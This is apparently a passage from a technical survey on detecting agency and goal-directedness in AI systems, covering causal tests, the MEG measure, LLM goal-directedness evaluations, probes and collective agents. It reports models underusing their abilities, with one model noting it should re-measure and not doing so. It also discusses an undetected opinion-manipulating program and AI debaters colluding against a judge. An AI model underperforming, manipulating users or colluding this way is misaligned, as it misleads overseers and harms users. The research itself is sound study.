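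An analyst could also try many frames and report only the conclusions that hold in all of them. Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables would narrow the search. They say an experimenter should know how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. A variable's possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. A table therefore shouldn't include the hut's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, since nobody can change one without changing the other.

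Many variable sets would satisfy these rules, and Kenton and colleagues don't prove that they would all give the same result. In the examples here, the choice of variables affects what goal the agent appears to have more than whether an agent is detected. The mouse still counts as an agent when the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the variable set, but it seems to have a different goal.

Another reply is that people often agree about what is an agent, and this agreement needs explaining. *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, an online essay, compares it to the repeated evolution of crab-like animals from different ancestors. Something other than shared descent must explain why those animals are similar. Likewise, if observers with different starting assumptions keep classifying the same things as agents, something about those things probably explains the agreement.

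This is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy, and human agreement is weak evidence for it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, to agree, people must share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they didn't learn from observation. On that view, human observers don't reach the same answer independently. Agreement between methods built on very different assumptions would be more convincing.

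Others reject the idea that agency depends on an observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that this idea leads to an infinite regress, because if a system needs an outside agent to draw its boundary, that agent needs another to draw its own, and so on. The regress is a problem for the claim that observers *make* things into agents. It is less of a problem for detection, since an observer can detect a system's boundary without anyone having detected the observer's, just as a person can measure somebody else's height without having been measured.

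*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that observers need to examine the mechanisms inside a system as well as its behaviour, because very different processes can produce the same outward performance. The results in the two papers on the intentional stance don't rule this out, because they concern only outward behaviour. A mouse that wants the cheese and one that wants to avoid it but is very bad at doing so might differ inside even if they always do the same thing. But to tell them apart, an observer would first have to decide what inside a mouse counts as wanting.

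## What the methods can identify in a trained network

Suppose engineers train a neural network to play the mouse in a version of the game that has no ice and always puts the cheese on the right. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until it reliably gets the cheese. The engineers then freeze the weights and move the cheese to the left. If the network has only learned to go right, it will still go right.

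As with the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues generally count a frozen policy as an agent only together with the process that made it, because training with the cheese on the left would have produced a network that goes left. Testing the policy and its training process together identifies what training rewards, but reveals little about how the finished network behaves in a new situation. Suppose a second network played the same training games and learned to step towards any cheese it sees. To test either network together with its training process, the experimenter moves the cheese, retrains the network and measures the new policy. Both retrained networks get the cheese, so the test gives the same diagram for both. But if the experimenter runs the original frozen networks with the cheese on the left, only the second one gets it.

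### Learning within a conversation

Language models, which are networks trained to continue text, are harder to classify. Their weights are usually frozen during use, but each answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so a model can learn a new rule during the conversation, which is called *in-context learning*. MacDermott and colleagues note in their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that people can teach language models some things in the prompt, the text a model receives.

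A language model could adapt to a change in how its actions affect the world, as Kenton and colleagues require of an agent, without any change to its weights. For example, a frozen model might control a character in a simulated world where an experimenter lowers the strength of gravity. The character's first few jumps would go too far, and the model would respond by making it push off more gently.

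The original verdict does not seem defensible on the grounds that the model's real policy is the complete rule from conversations to actions, which stayed the same throughout. On that view, the model is like the mouse that can see the cheese, which changes its action without changing its policy. But then the bandit algorithm that Kenton and colleagues use to explain their mechanism arrows would not count as an agent either, because its code never changes. It adapts only because it has stored the results of earlier rounds. A language model stores earlier rounds in its conversation, and it would be odd if the place of storage decided whether something was an agent.

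The verdict therefore depends on what the analyst counts as the policy and how long they give it to adapt. After the ice starts carrying the player the wrong way, three networks would behave as follows:

| Network | Adapts with frozen weights? | Adapts if retrained? |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | No | Yes |
| Steps towards the cheese it sees | No | Yes |
| Learns from earlier rounds of a conversation | Yes | Yes |

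### Running the causal test in a prompt

An experimenter could run the test on a language model by playing the mouse's game in text. In the first twenty rounds of each conversation, the experimenter dictates the moves, ten left and ten right, and reports where the character ended up and whether it got the cheese. The model then chooses for itself. With the original ice and cheese, one direction succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%, so the better direction will have produced more cheese in about 95% of conversations. The experimenter repeats this many times under four kinds of change:

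1. Reverse the ice. A model that pursues the cheese should switch direction.
2. Move the cheese to the other side. It should switch again.
3. Reverse the ice while a coin decides who gets the cheese. The ice should no longer affect its choices.
4. Move the cheese while putting the character on a random square, whatever the model answers. The cheese's position should no longer affect its choices.

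The fourth change is especially useful with language models, which may answer "left" only because that word keeps appearing near "cheese". Such a model would still answer "left" when its answer has no effect on anything, so the response would fail the second condition for a terminal edge.

If the model passes, the experimenter has found a goal that the model pursues in those conversations. A prompt to avoid the cheese might produce the opposite goal with the same weights. The experimenter should therefore treat the prompt as a variable and not attribute either goal to the network in general.

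*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes a partial version of this experiment. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. This is roughly what we would expect if the key was mainly a means to the goal.

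The key still had some influence on the model's moves. In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's mistaken moves went towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids with no key (71.4% against 75.5%). The researchers suggest that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. A strict yes-or-no test might count the key as a second thing the model values, which would greatly overstate a weak habit.

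### Grading a policy

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a graded measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better an analyst can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a certain utility than by guessing at random.

To turn a utility into predictions, they build a family of model policies, one for each level of success that a policy could achieve. Each is the most random policy that reaches its level, so it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, the model policies have the form

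$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}$$

The number $\beta$ represents how reliably the system picks good actions. At zero it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it increasingly takes the best action. A negative $\beta$ represents a system that prefers bad actions. If there are $A$ possible actions at each step $t$, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

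$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{A}\right)\right]$$

Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and the right, there is no ice, and a mouse that sees the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. The mouse's utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best-fitting $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, at which the model matches the mouse's 80% rate. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under this model and −0.69 under random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

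A mouse that always goes *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an analyst could attach a minus sign to such scores. The wind-up toy that always goes right scores zero, since it reaches the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the right, the toy would also score 0.69. MEG would give it this score because it compares the goal with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues' test compares the goal with reaction rules such as "go right".

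### Calculating the score

When the analyst knows the utility, the algorithm starts with a guess for $\beta$ and works backwards from the last step to find the model policy. It then compares the average utility of the real policy with that of the model policy, raising $\beta$ if the real policy does better and lowering it if the real policy does worse. Repeating these steps leads to the best $\beta$ because the fit has only one peak.

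When the utility is unknown, a second neural network represents it. The algorithm adjusts this network's weights along with $\beta$ to find the utility that best predicts the behaviour. The search can get stuck before finding the best utility, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score. Both versions require the analyst to run different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

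They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The player starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them. Wind pushes it an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The researchers extended the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and scored the best policy for each version:

| Length of goal region | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility found |
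|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The second column falls mostly because more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy aims at it. The third column stays high because each policy consistently heads for the nearest goal squares, which looks like a preference for those squares in particular. In the first row, the utility found by the search scored worse than the environment's own reward, so the search probably missed the best utility.

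Scores fell sharply when the researchers added random moves. Measured against the environment's reward, a policy that moved at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. A likely reason is that MEG's model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies were just as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. Measured against the best utility found, the policy with 10% random moves still scored 26.1, so the analyst's choice of utility made a large difference.

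The choice of variables also affects the score. A deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility can depend directly on the policy's actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. They also prove that if a choice affects a target only through intermediate variables, the policy scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. The mouse on the ice therefore scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese. Unlike the causal test, MEG cannot separate ends from means, although MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying it to behaviour under interventions.

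### Separating effort from ability

A weak player and an unwilling one may get the same score on a measure based on performance. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. If $R$ is its average result on a task, $R_0$ the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ the best result that its abilities allow, then

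$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was 5 to 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. Random towers average 15 centimetres. If a model's measuring ability would let it average 17 centimetres but it averages only 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

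To estimate $R_c$, the researchers tested each ability separately and then simulated a model that used all of them fully. For the tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and calculated which blocks it would have picked with errors of that size. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, and build the towers while random actions and irrelevant text interfered.

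The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring it to full use of its abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use.

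The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, and in roughly the same order in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling. This is reasonable evidence that the measure captures a stable difference between models. The results exclude reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. The calculation assumes that models use more of their ability on small tasks than on large ones. If a model underused its ability equally on both, $R_c$ would be too low and the model's score too high.

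The main limitation for agent detection is that the researchers supplied the goal. A model trained to keep its answers short might take few measurements because it was pursuing brevity rather than the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that the test measures only how far a model pursues the prompted goal.

### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode an accurate model of how its actions change the world. The proof includes a way to extract that model from the policy's choices between goals.

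Suppose an experimenter plans 100 slides on the ice and offers a network two goals. One is for more than $k$ of the slides to take it where it chose to go, and the other is for at most $k$ to do so. The network's first move shows which goal it has picked. A competent network picks the more likely goal, so as the experimenter raises $k$, its choice switches at around 75. The experimenter can then infer that the ice takes the network where it chose to go about 75% of the time.

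The theorem gives a limit on the error. Suppose a policy can handle any goal made up of at most $n$ steps in order, with a chance of success at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another and $\hat P$ is the extracted estimate, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the ice, $P$ is 0.75. If the policy is perfect and $n$ is 101, the error is at most about 0.06. If the policy's chance of success is only half the best possible, the error is at most about 0.09 for the same $n$, and about 0.03 for goals of 1,001 steps. A policy that often fails at very long tasks may therefore still have to encode an accurate model. A policy that pursues only the immediate results of its actions doesn't need to encode one.

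Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained policies failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error fell at about the predicted rate as the policies learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem supports the inference that a network whose behaviour encodes no accurate world model cannot be competent at a wide range of long tasks. Finding a world model does not show that a network is an agent, because a weather simulator can contain an excellent one without pursuing anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the network plans with it. Their proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the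 result to agents that see only part of it, and to less general agents.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) is more closely related to the causal test. It proves that an agent that does well after a wide range of changes to how its world works must have learned an approximate causal model. If a system adapts only through retraining, though, the causal model may be spread across many retrained networks, and no single frozen network has to contain it.

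### Looking for traces of a goal inside

Researchers can run all of these tests without looking inside the network, but they can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it calculates on the way from input to output. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, from 2024, was an early attempt. It defines a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by choosing a random reward and finding a good policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by a less goal-directed method, such as picking a policy at random. A stricter version uses *sparse* rewards, which are non-zero in only a few situations and so require more planning ahead.

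A classifier trained to tell the two sources apart provides an estimate of the ratio. If it gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from the more goal-directed source, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In 10,000 random decision problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with high scores tended to keep moving and to reach states with more options.

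They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on math problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each answer, and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. A classifier trained on activations from models fine-tuned on one set of problems correctly ranked models fine-tuned on another set by how many tokens per answer they had learned from. Its accuracy was above 70% for the models that learned from every token.

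This shows that training leaves a detectable trace, but it is weak evidence that goals can be detected. Learning from one random token per answer only loosely resembles pursuing a distant reward, and the researchers had no independent way to check which models were more goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether classifiers could identify the task from the raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that networks can implement the same goal in very different ways, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For instance, a mouse might search for something yellow and find cheese because cheese is the only yellow thing around. The experiment is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, since it used small networks and better classifiers might have succeeded. But the mouse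 example is a good reason not to expect the whole goal to be inside the system.

The study of GPT-OSS-20B went beyond general signs of goal-directedness by training *probes*, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from activations, to reconstruct the grid. On 11 by 11 grids, the best probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly. It usually placed the player and the goal close to their true positions but located walls poorly. Another probe predicted the model's next move from activations recorded after the model had reasoned about the problem. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

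The decoded maps also helped explain mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement may be chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in an open grid, so some wrong moves would count as right even on a very inaccurate map.

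A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the model used the information, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the player or goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read from, had no effect. The evidence that these maps guide the model's behaviour is still weak.

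### Looking for an agent among the activations

One might expect an agent to contain a map and a plan, but these researchers already knew what was acting and which square was its goal. To locate an agent nobody had pointed out, an analyst would have to treat the activations as the set of variables and work out which of them belong together. The probes read 2,880 activations for each token in a layer, and there are about $10^{867}$ ways to divide that many variables into a system and its environment.

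The GPT-OSS-20B study did not attempt such a search. As a smaller step for future work, MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG for utilities that depend on a network's hidden states (its internal activations). This might reveal a goal, such as "something yellow", as the network represents it. But activations near the output nearly determine the action, so including them could bring back the trivial result that every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions.

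The architecture of these networks would cause problems for the other methods. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds to the activations it receives and passes the result to the next layer. Information therefore persists by default, so a group of activations that merely carried a copy of the input forward could get a high individuality score. Boundaries would also be too easy to find. During a single pass through the network, an analyst who knows every activation in one layer learns nothing more about the later layers from the earlier ones. Every complete layer is therefore a Markov blanket, whatever the network is doing.

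The causal test has one clear advantage inside a network, because an experimenter can set any activation exactly and rerun the same input repeatedly. But if the mechanisms are the frozen rules that connect the activations, changing one rule leaves the others unchanged, so the test would find no mechanism arrows and therefore no decisions. The experimenter could resume training after each change and let the other rules adjust. Since training adjusts the rules in whatever way improves the rewarded result, the test would probably label many parts of the network as decisions serving the same utility, and the agent it found would again be the training process.

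## Counting agents in systems with several components

Some programs have parts that learn different things, which makes it hard to say how many agents they contain. In an *actor-critic* program, a common design in reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues show that an analyst may reasonably describe such a program as two agents or as one, depending on which variables the analyst records.

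### An actor and a critic on the ice

Suppose an actor-critic program plays the mouse on the original ice, where going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30% of the time. The full system has six variables:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $Q$ | The critic's ratings of "left" and "right" |
| $A$ | The actor's move |
| $S$ | The position the move leads to |
| $R$ | The reward, which is 1 for getting the cheese and 0 otherwise |
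| $Y$ | The critic's rating of the move the actor made |
| $W$ | The critic's accuracy, $-(R-Y)^2$ |

Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximizing only the rating it receives, $Y$, and the critic as maximizing only its accuracy, $W$. The critic is most accurate on average when it rates each move at its true chance of success. It therefore rates left at 0.30 and right at 0.70, and the actor goes right.

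If the experimenter reverses the ice, the critic learns to swap its ratings and the actor switches to going left. But when leave-one-out discovery tests whether the actor responds to the ice, it holds the critic's ratings at their old values. Going right is still rated higher, so the actor keeps going right. The procedure therefore draws arrows from the ice to the critic's rule and from the critic's rule to the actor's policy, but not from the ice to the actor's policy.

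The procedure then tests what each part values. The actor changes its policy if the experimenter rewards it for choosing badly rated moves, and the critic changes its ratings if the experimenter rewards it for predicting half the true reward. Both responses are terminal, and no terminal edge connects the actor's pair of variables to the critic's, so the procedure reports two agents. The actor pursues high ratings, the critic pursues accuracy, and neither values the cheese.

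If the analyst records only the move, the position and the reward, the critic is no longer in the variable set, so it isn't held fixed and can relearn after every change. When the analyst reverses the ice or moves the cheese, the actor's policy changes too. The system now looks like one agent that wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a means of getting it. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, at different levels of detail.

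### A diagram that wrongly clears the program

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a problem with using influence diagrams to check a system's incentives. An engineer might reasonably draw the actor-critic program with the critic as the only agent and the actor's move as a chance variable, since the actor only acts on the critic's output.

Under the usual check, a single agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. In the engineer's diagram, the path runs from the critic's ratings to the rating of the chosen move and then to the critic's accuracy. The position and the reward are not on it, so the engineer would conclude that the program is not trying to influence either. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is wrong in any practical sense, because the program learns to go wherever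 the cheese is. The mistake is harmless on the ice, but if the state were a user's opinions and the reward were clicks, the engineer would conclude that a program that had learned to manipulate people was not trying to influence their opinions.

The causal test catches the modelling mistake because it labels the actor's move as a decision. Correcting the diagram solves only part of the problem, because the actor's path to its own utility runs straight from its move to the rating and also bypasses the position and the reward. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that the single-agent check finds that neither part has an incentive to influence the state. An engineer who checked the parts one by one would again be falsely reassured.

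Kenton and colleagues say that the check doesn't apply to diagrams with two agents, and that a suitable replacement would have to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic. The less detailed, three-variable diagram is safer to use in this case. It already gives the right answer, because the position lies on the path from the move to the reward.

### Whether a coarser description keeps the agent

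In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Kenton used the actor-critic program as an example of how coarse-graining can change the number of agents. He expected that at least one agent would still be present after coarse-graining, but this remains unproved.

Kenton's expectation can't hold for every coarse-graining. Suppose one mouse wants the cheese, another wants to avoid it, and the analyst records only how many mice go right. When the experimenter moves the cheese or reverses the ice, the mice swap sides and the count stays at one. Because the count never changes, the test finds no agents, although there are two. The expectation may still hold for the coarse-grainings that analysts would normally choose, but someone would have to specify which ones those are.

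### A human and a robot with the same goal

The causal test can also merge agents even when the analyst has recorded every variable. Kenton and colleagues discuss an *assistance game*, in which a human knows what they want and a robot has to infer it from what the human does. For example, a human who wants either tea or coffee points left or right, and the robot then brings one of the drinks. Both get the same utility, which is high if the human gets the drink they wanted.

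The procedure reports a single agent because terminal edges link the human's pointing and the robot's choice of drink to the same utility. The correctness theorem doesn't cover this case, because its first assumption rules out shared utilities. Detectors based on statistical boundaries also merge agents, but because the agents' behaviour is related rather than because they share a goal.

Kenton and colleagues believe the mechanised graph is correct but the grouping rule needs repair. They suggest using *sufficient recall*, an idea from Milch and Koller (2008). An agent has sufficient recall if the rules for its own decisions don't depend on one another in a loop. A person who remembers what they knew and did can plan their last decision first and work backwards, so no loop arises. But the best way for the human to point depends on how the robot interprets pointing, and vice versa, which is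 a loop and would be a sign of two agents.

This is only a suggestion for future work, and it might split some individuals into more than one agent. For example, someone who leaves themselves a coloured sticker as a reminder, and later forgets what the colour meant, has the same problem as the human and the robot. How they should read the sticker depends on how they chose the colour, and how they should choose the colour depends on how they will read it.

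### When a single-agent model is good enough

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if a model that treats its joint actions as those of one rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, including after interventions. The members don't need a leader, shared beliefs or even the same goals.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility and a notion of rationality, both of which can be varied. A component is an agent if its policy is rational for that utility under every setting of the other mechanisms. In the main version, "rational" means choosing a best response to everything else. Every component meets this definition if the utility is constant, so they call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The wind-up toy that always goes right is therefore at most a trivial agent.

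To get from several agents to one, they use *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. The analyst decides which detailed variables each simple variable represents. They also choose a rule $\tau$ for translating values, and a rule $\omega$ for translating changes to the mechanisms. The simple model is valid if, for every change $y$ that has a translation,

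$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\mid \text{change } y\big)=P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*\mid \text{change } \omega(y)\big)$$

Here $V$ stands for the detailed variables and $V^*$ for the simple ones. Making a change in the detailed system and then summarising the result must give the same answer as making the translated change in the simple model. If the detailed system can settle into several outcomes, the simple model must have a matching set of outcomes.

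Kenton and colleagues had drawn the one-agent version of the actor-critic program without proving that it was valid. Jørgensen and colleagues supply the proof. Let $s_a$ be the probability that move $a$ leads to the right-hand square, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the probabilities of finding cheese on the right and on the left. A correct critic gives the rating

$$Q(a)=s_a r_1+(1-s_a)r_0$$

and the actor picks the move with the highest rating. The right-hand side is also the expected reward. An agent that wanted only the cheese would choose the same move for every possible ice and every placing of the cheese, so the one-agent model makes the same predictions as the two-agent model.

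The simple model has no variable for the critic, so it can't predict what happens if somebody tampers with the ratings. The equivalence proof also assumes that the critic rates both moves correctly. The critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on how accurately the critic rates the move the actor makes. Suppose that, on the reversed ice, the critic correctly rates going right at 0.30 but rates going left at 0.10, although going left would succeed 70% of the time. The actor keeps going right, the critic's rating of that move stays accurate, and neither has a reason to change. A single agent that wanted the cheese would go left. An actor-critic program that rarely tries the other move may therefore not behave like a single agent.

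### Sharing a goal without acting as one

The same framework treats shared goals differently from Kenton and colleagues' grouping rule. In one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a utility of 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. The agents could be a human and a robot trying to meet at one of two doors, where the north door is better than the south.

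If each instance chooses a best response to the other, they could settle on either door, because when one always goes to the south door, the other does best by going there too. A single agent controlling both would always pick the north door. The one-agent model therefore fails the test, because it leaves out an outcome that the real pair could reach. If each instance instead assumes that the other will adapt, both go to the north door and the one-agent model is valid. Kenton and colleagues' rule would merge the pair in either case, because it depends only on which utility their policies respond to.

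This difference is useful for safety because two AI systems with the same goal may still fail to coordinate. It also means an analyst can't count the agents without knowing how they reason about one another.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a first result about when a collective agent cannot exist. A summary variable can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the mechanisms it represents responds to any other mechanism. The theorem requires that every change in the simple model correspond to some change in the detailed one, and that the summary keep all the information in the variables that the supposed agent observes.

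The last condition matters because a summary can make a fixed policy seem to adapt. For example, suppose a mouse always steps towards the cheese it sees. If the summary records that cheese is visible but not where it is, the mouse could seem to change its policy when the cheese goes from being mostly on the right to mostly on the left.

One proposed use of the theorem is in *debate*, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. Debate would stop working if the systems acted as one agent with some goal other than the truth. The theorem could in principle rule this out, but only for systems whose policies don't respond to one another or to anything else. Language models that learn within a conversation, the systems for which people would most want this guarantee, don't meet that condition. Jørgensen and colleagues present the theorem as a first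 example and say that a more complete theory is needed.

### Countries as agents

Exact agreement between two models is rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tested an approximate version. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. The experimenter reduces some citizens' preference for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and the countries settle into a new equilibrium.

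The one-agent-per-country model gives each country a utility of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how changes in citizens' preferences translate into changes in a country's preferences. The researchers then tested its predictions on 500 new interventions, and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention. The errors below are averages, added up over the five countries:

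| Voting method | Error of the country-as-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that make honest voting best (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first method picks the level that maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities. This sum has the same form as the country's utility, so the model was bound to be valid, and the result mainly confirms that the network trained properly. Median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed that a country using it would behave as if it had one set of preferences.

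The third result shows that the model can't predict a country whose decision-maker changes at random. It doesn't show that nobody is pursuing a goal, since one citizen's goals determine each decision. The experiment also doesn't compare the country-as-agent model with a model that has no goals in it, a comparison that mattered for Orseau and colleagues' test. A network trained to predict pollution directly from the citizens' preferences might have done as well. The 88.6% result therefore shows that treating the country as an agent works, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

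The framework describes only systems that have settled into an equilibrium, whereas groups of learning agents may keep changing their policies in cycles. It also needs a detailed model of the system or the ability to run the system many times. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents as a possible application but don't test any.

### Groups of language models

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, instead used information theory to test whether groups of language models have properties that their members lack. In his experiment, each agent in a group proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there were.

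Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target number. If the target is 123 and ten agents always make the same guess, their total is a multiple of ten, so it jumps between values like 120 and 130 and never reaches 123. The agents need to differ in ways that bring the total closer to the target.

The main experiments used groups of ten agents based on GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, with three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt gave only the rules. The persona prompt also gave each agent details such as a name, an occupation and a personality. The third prompt combined a persona with an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

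Two of Riedl's measures test for synergy, the information available only from several variables together. One takes each pair of agents and measures how much synergistic information their present guesses carry about their next guesses. The other compares the whole group with its members. If $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for its share of the target, the score is

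$$I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the members' separate predictions added together.

A positive score doesn't require the agents to interact. Suppose ten guessers ignore all feedback and their guesses drift independently, each with a correlation of 0.71 between one round and the next. If the guesses are normally distributed, the group's current error carries 0.50 bits of information about its next error. Each guesser's current guess carries about 0.037 bits about the group's next error, or 0.37 bits summed over all ten, so the score is 0.13 bits.

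Riedl therefore needed controls, so he compared each score with scores from shuffled records. One kind of shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's own pattern but broke any alignment between agents. The ten drifting guessers would score about the same after this shift, so they would not pass the test. Riedl also repeated the analysis with other estimators and with a baseline that contained no synergy between agents.

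*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) summarises the results. Both measures of synergy were significantly above zero. Agents with personas developed stable differences, such as some consistently guessing lower than others. Another measure was how much information three agents' guesses jointly give about the group's next error. It was indistinguishable from zero with the first two prompts but much higher when agents had to think about the others ($p = 2.9\times10^{-14}$). Synergy and redundancy (the information that agents share) predicted success only in combination, with an interaction coefficient of 0.24 ($p = 0.014$).

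### Coordination or a collective agent?

These results are good evidence that a prompt can change how language models coordinate, even when they can't communicate. The results don't show that the group is an agent. Riedl describes the groups with the third prompt as an "integrated, goal-directed unit", but the prompt gave every member the goal of hitting the target. The experiment didn't test whether the group had a goal of its own, the possibility that worries safety researchers.

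Synergy is also the wrong quantity for counting agents. Two coin tosses and a record of whether they differ have synergy but contain no agent. Ten copies of a program that always act identically have no synergy, because each carries the same information, yet a one-agent model could predict them perfectly. Riedl and Rosas also report synergy inside single language models, between components called attention heads. This synergy is strongest in the middle layers, and disabling the most synergistic heads harms performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. Since synergy can be positive both among the parts of one model and among several models, it doesn't show whether to count the parts, the models or the whole group as agents.

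A full decomposition also becomes impractical with six or more variables, so researchers study pairs and triplets instead. A group of ten agents has 45 pairs and 120 triplets, but a pattern that appears only when all ten are considered together may not show up in any of them.

A better test for a collective agent would be to change the game's rules, for example by making one agent's number count double. Once the group's behaviour settled, the experimenter would check whether a model that treats the group as one agent predicted the new behaviour. The model would also have to predict it better than a simple rule such as "every agent lowers its guess after hearing that the total was too high".

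### Which AI is liable?

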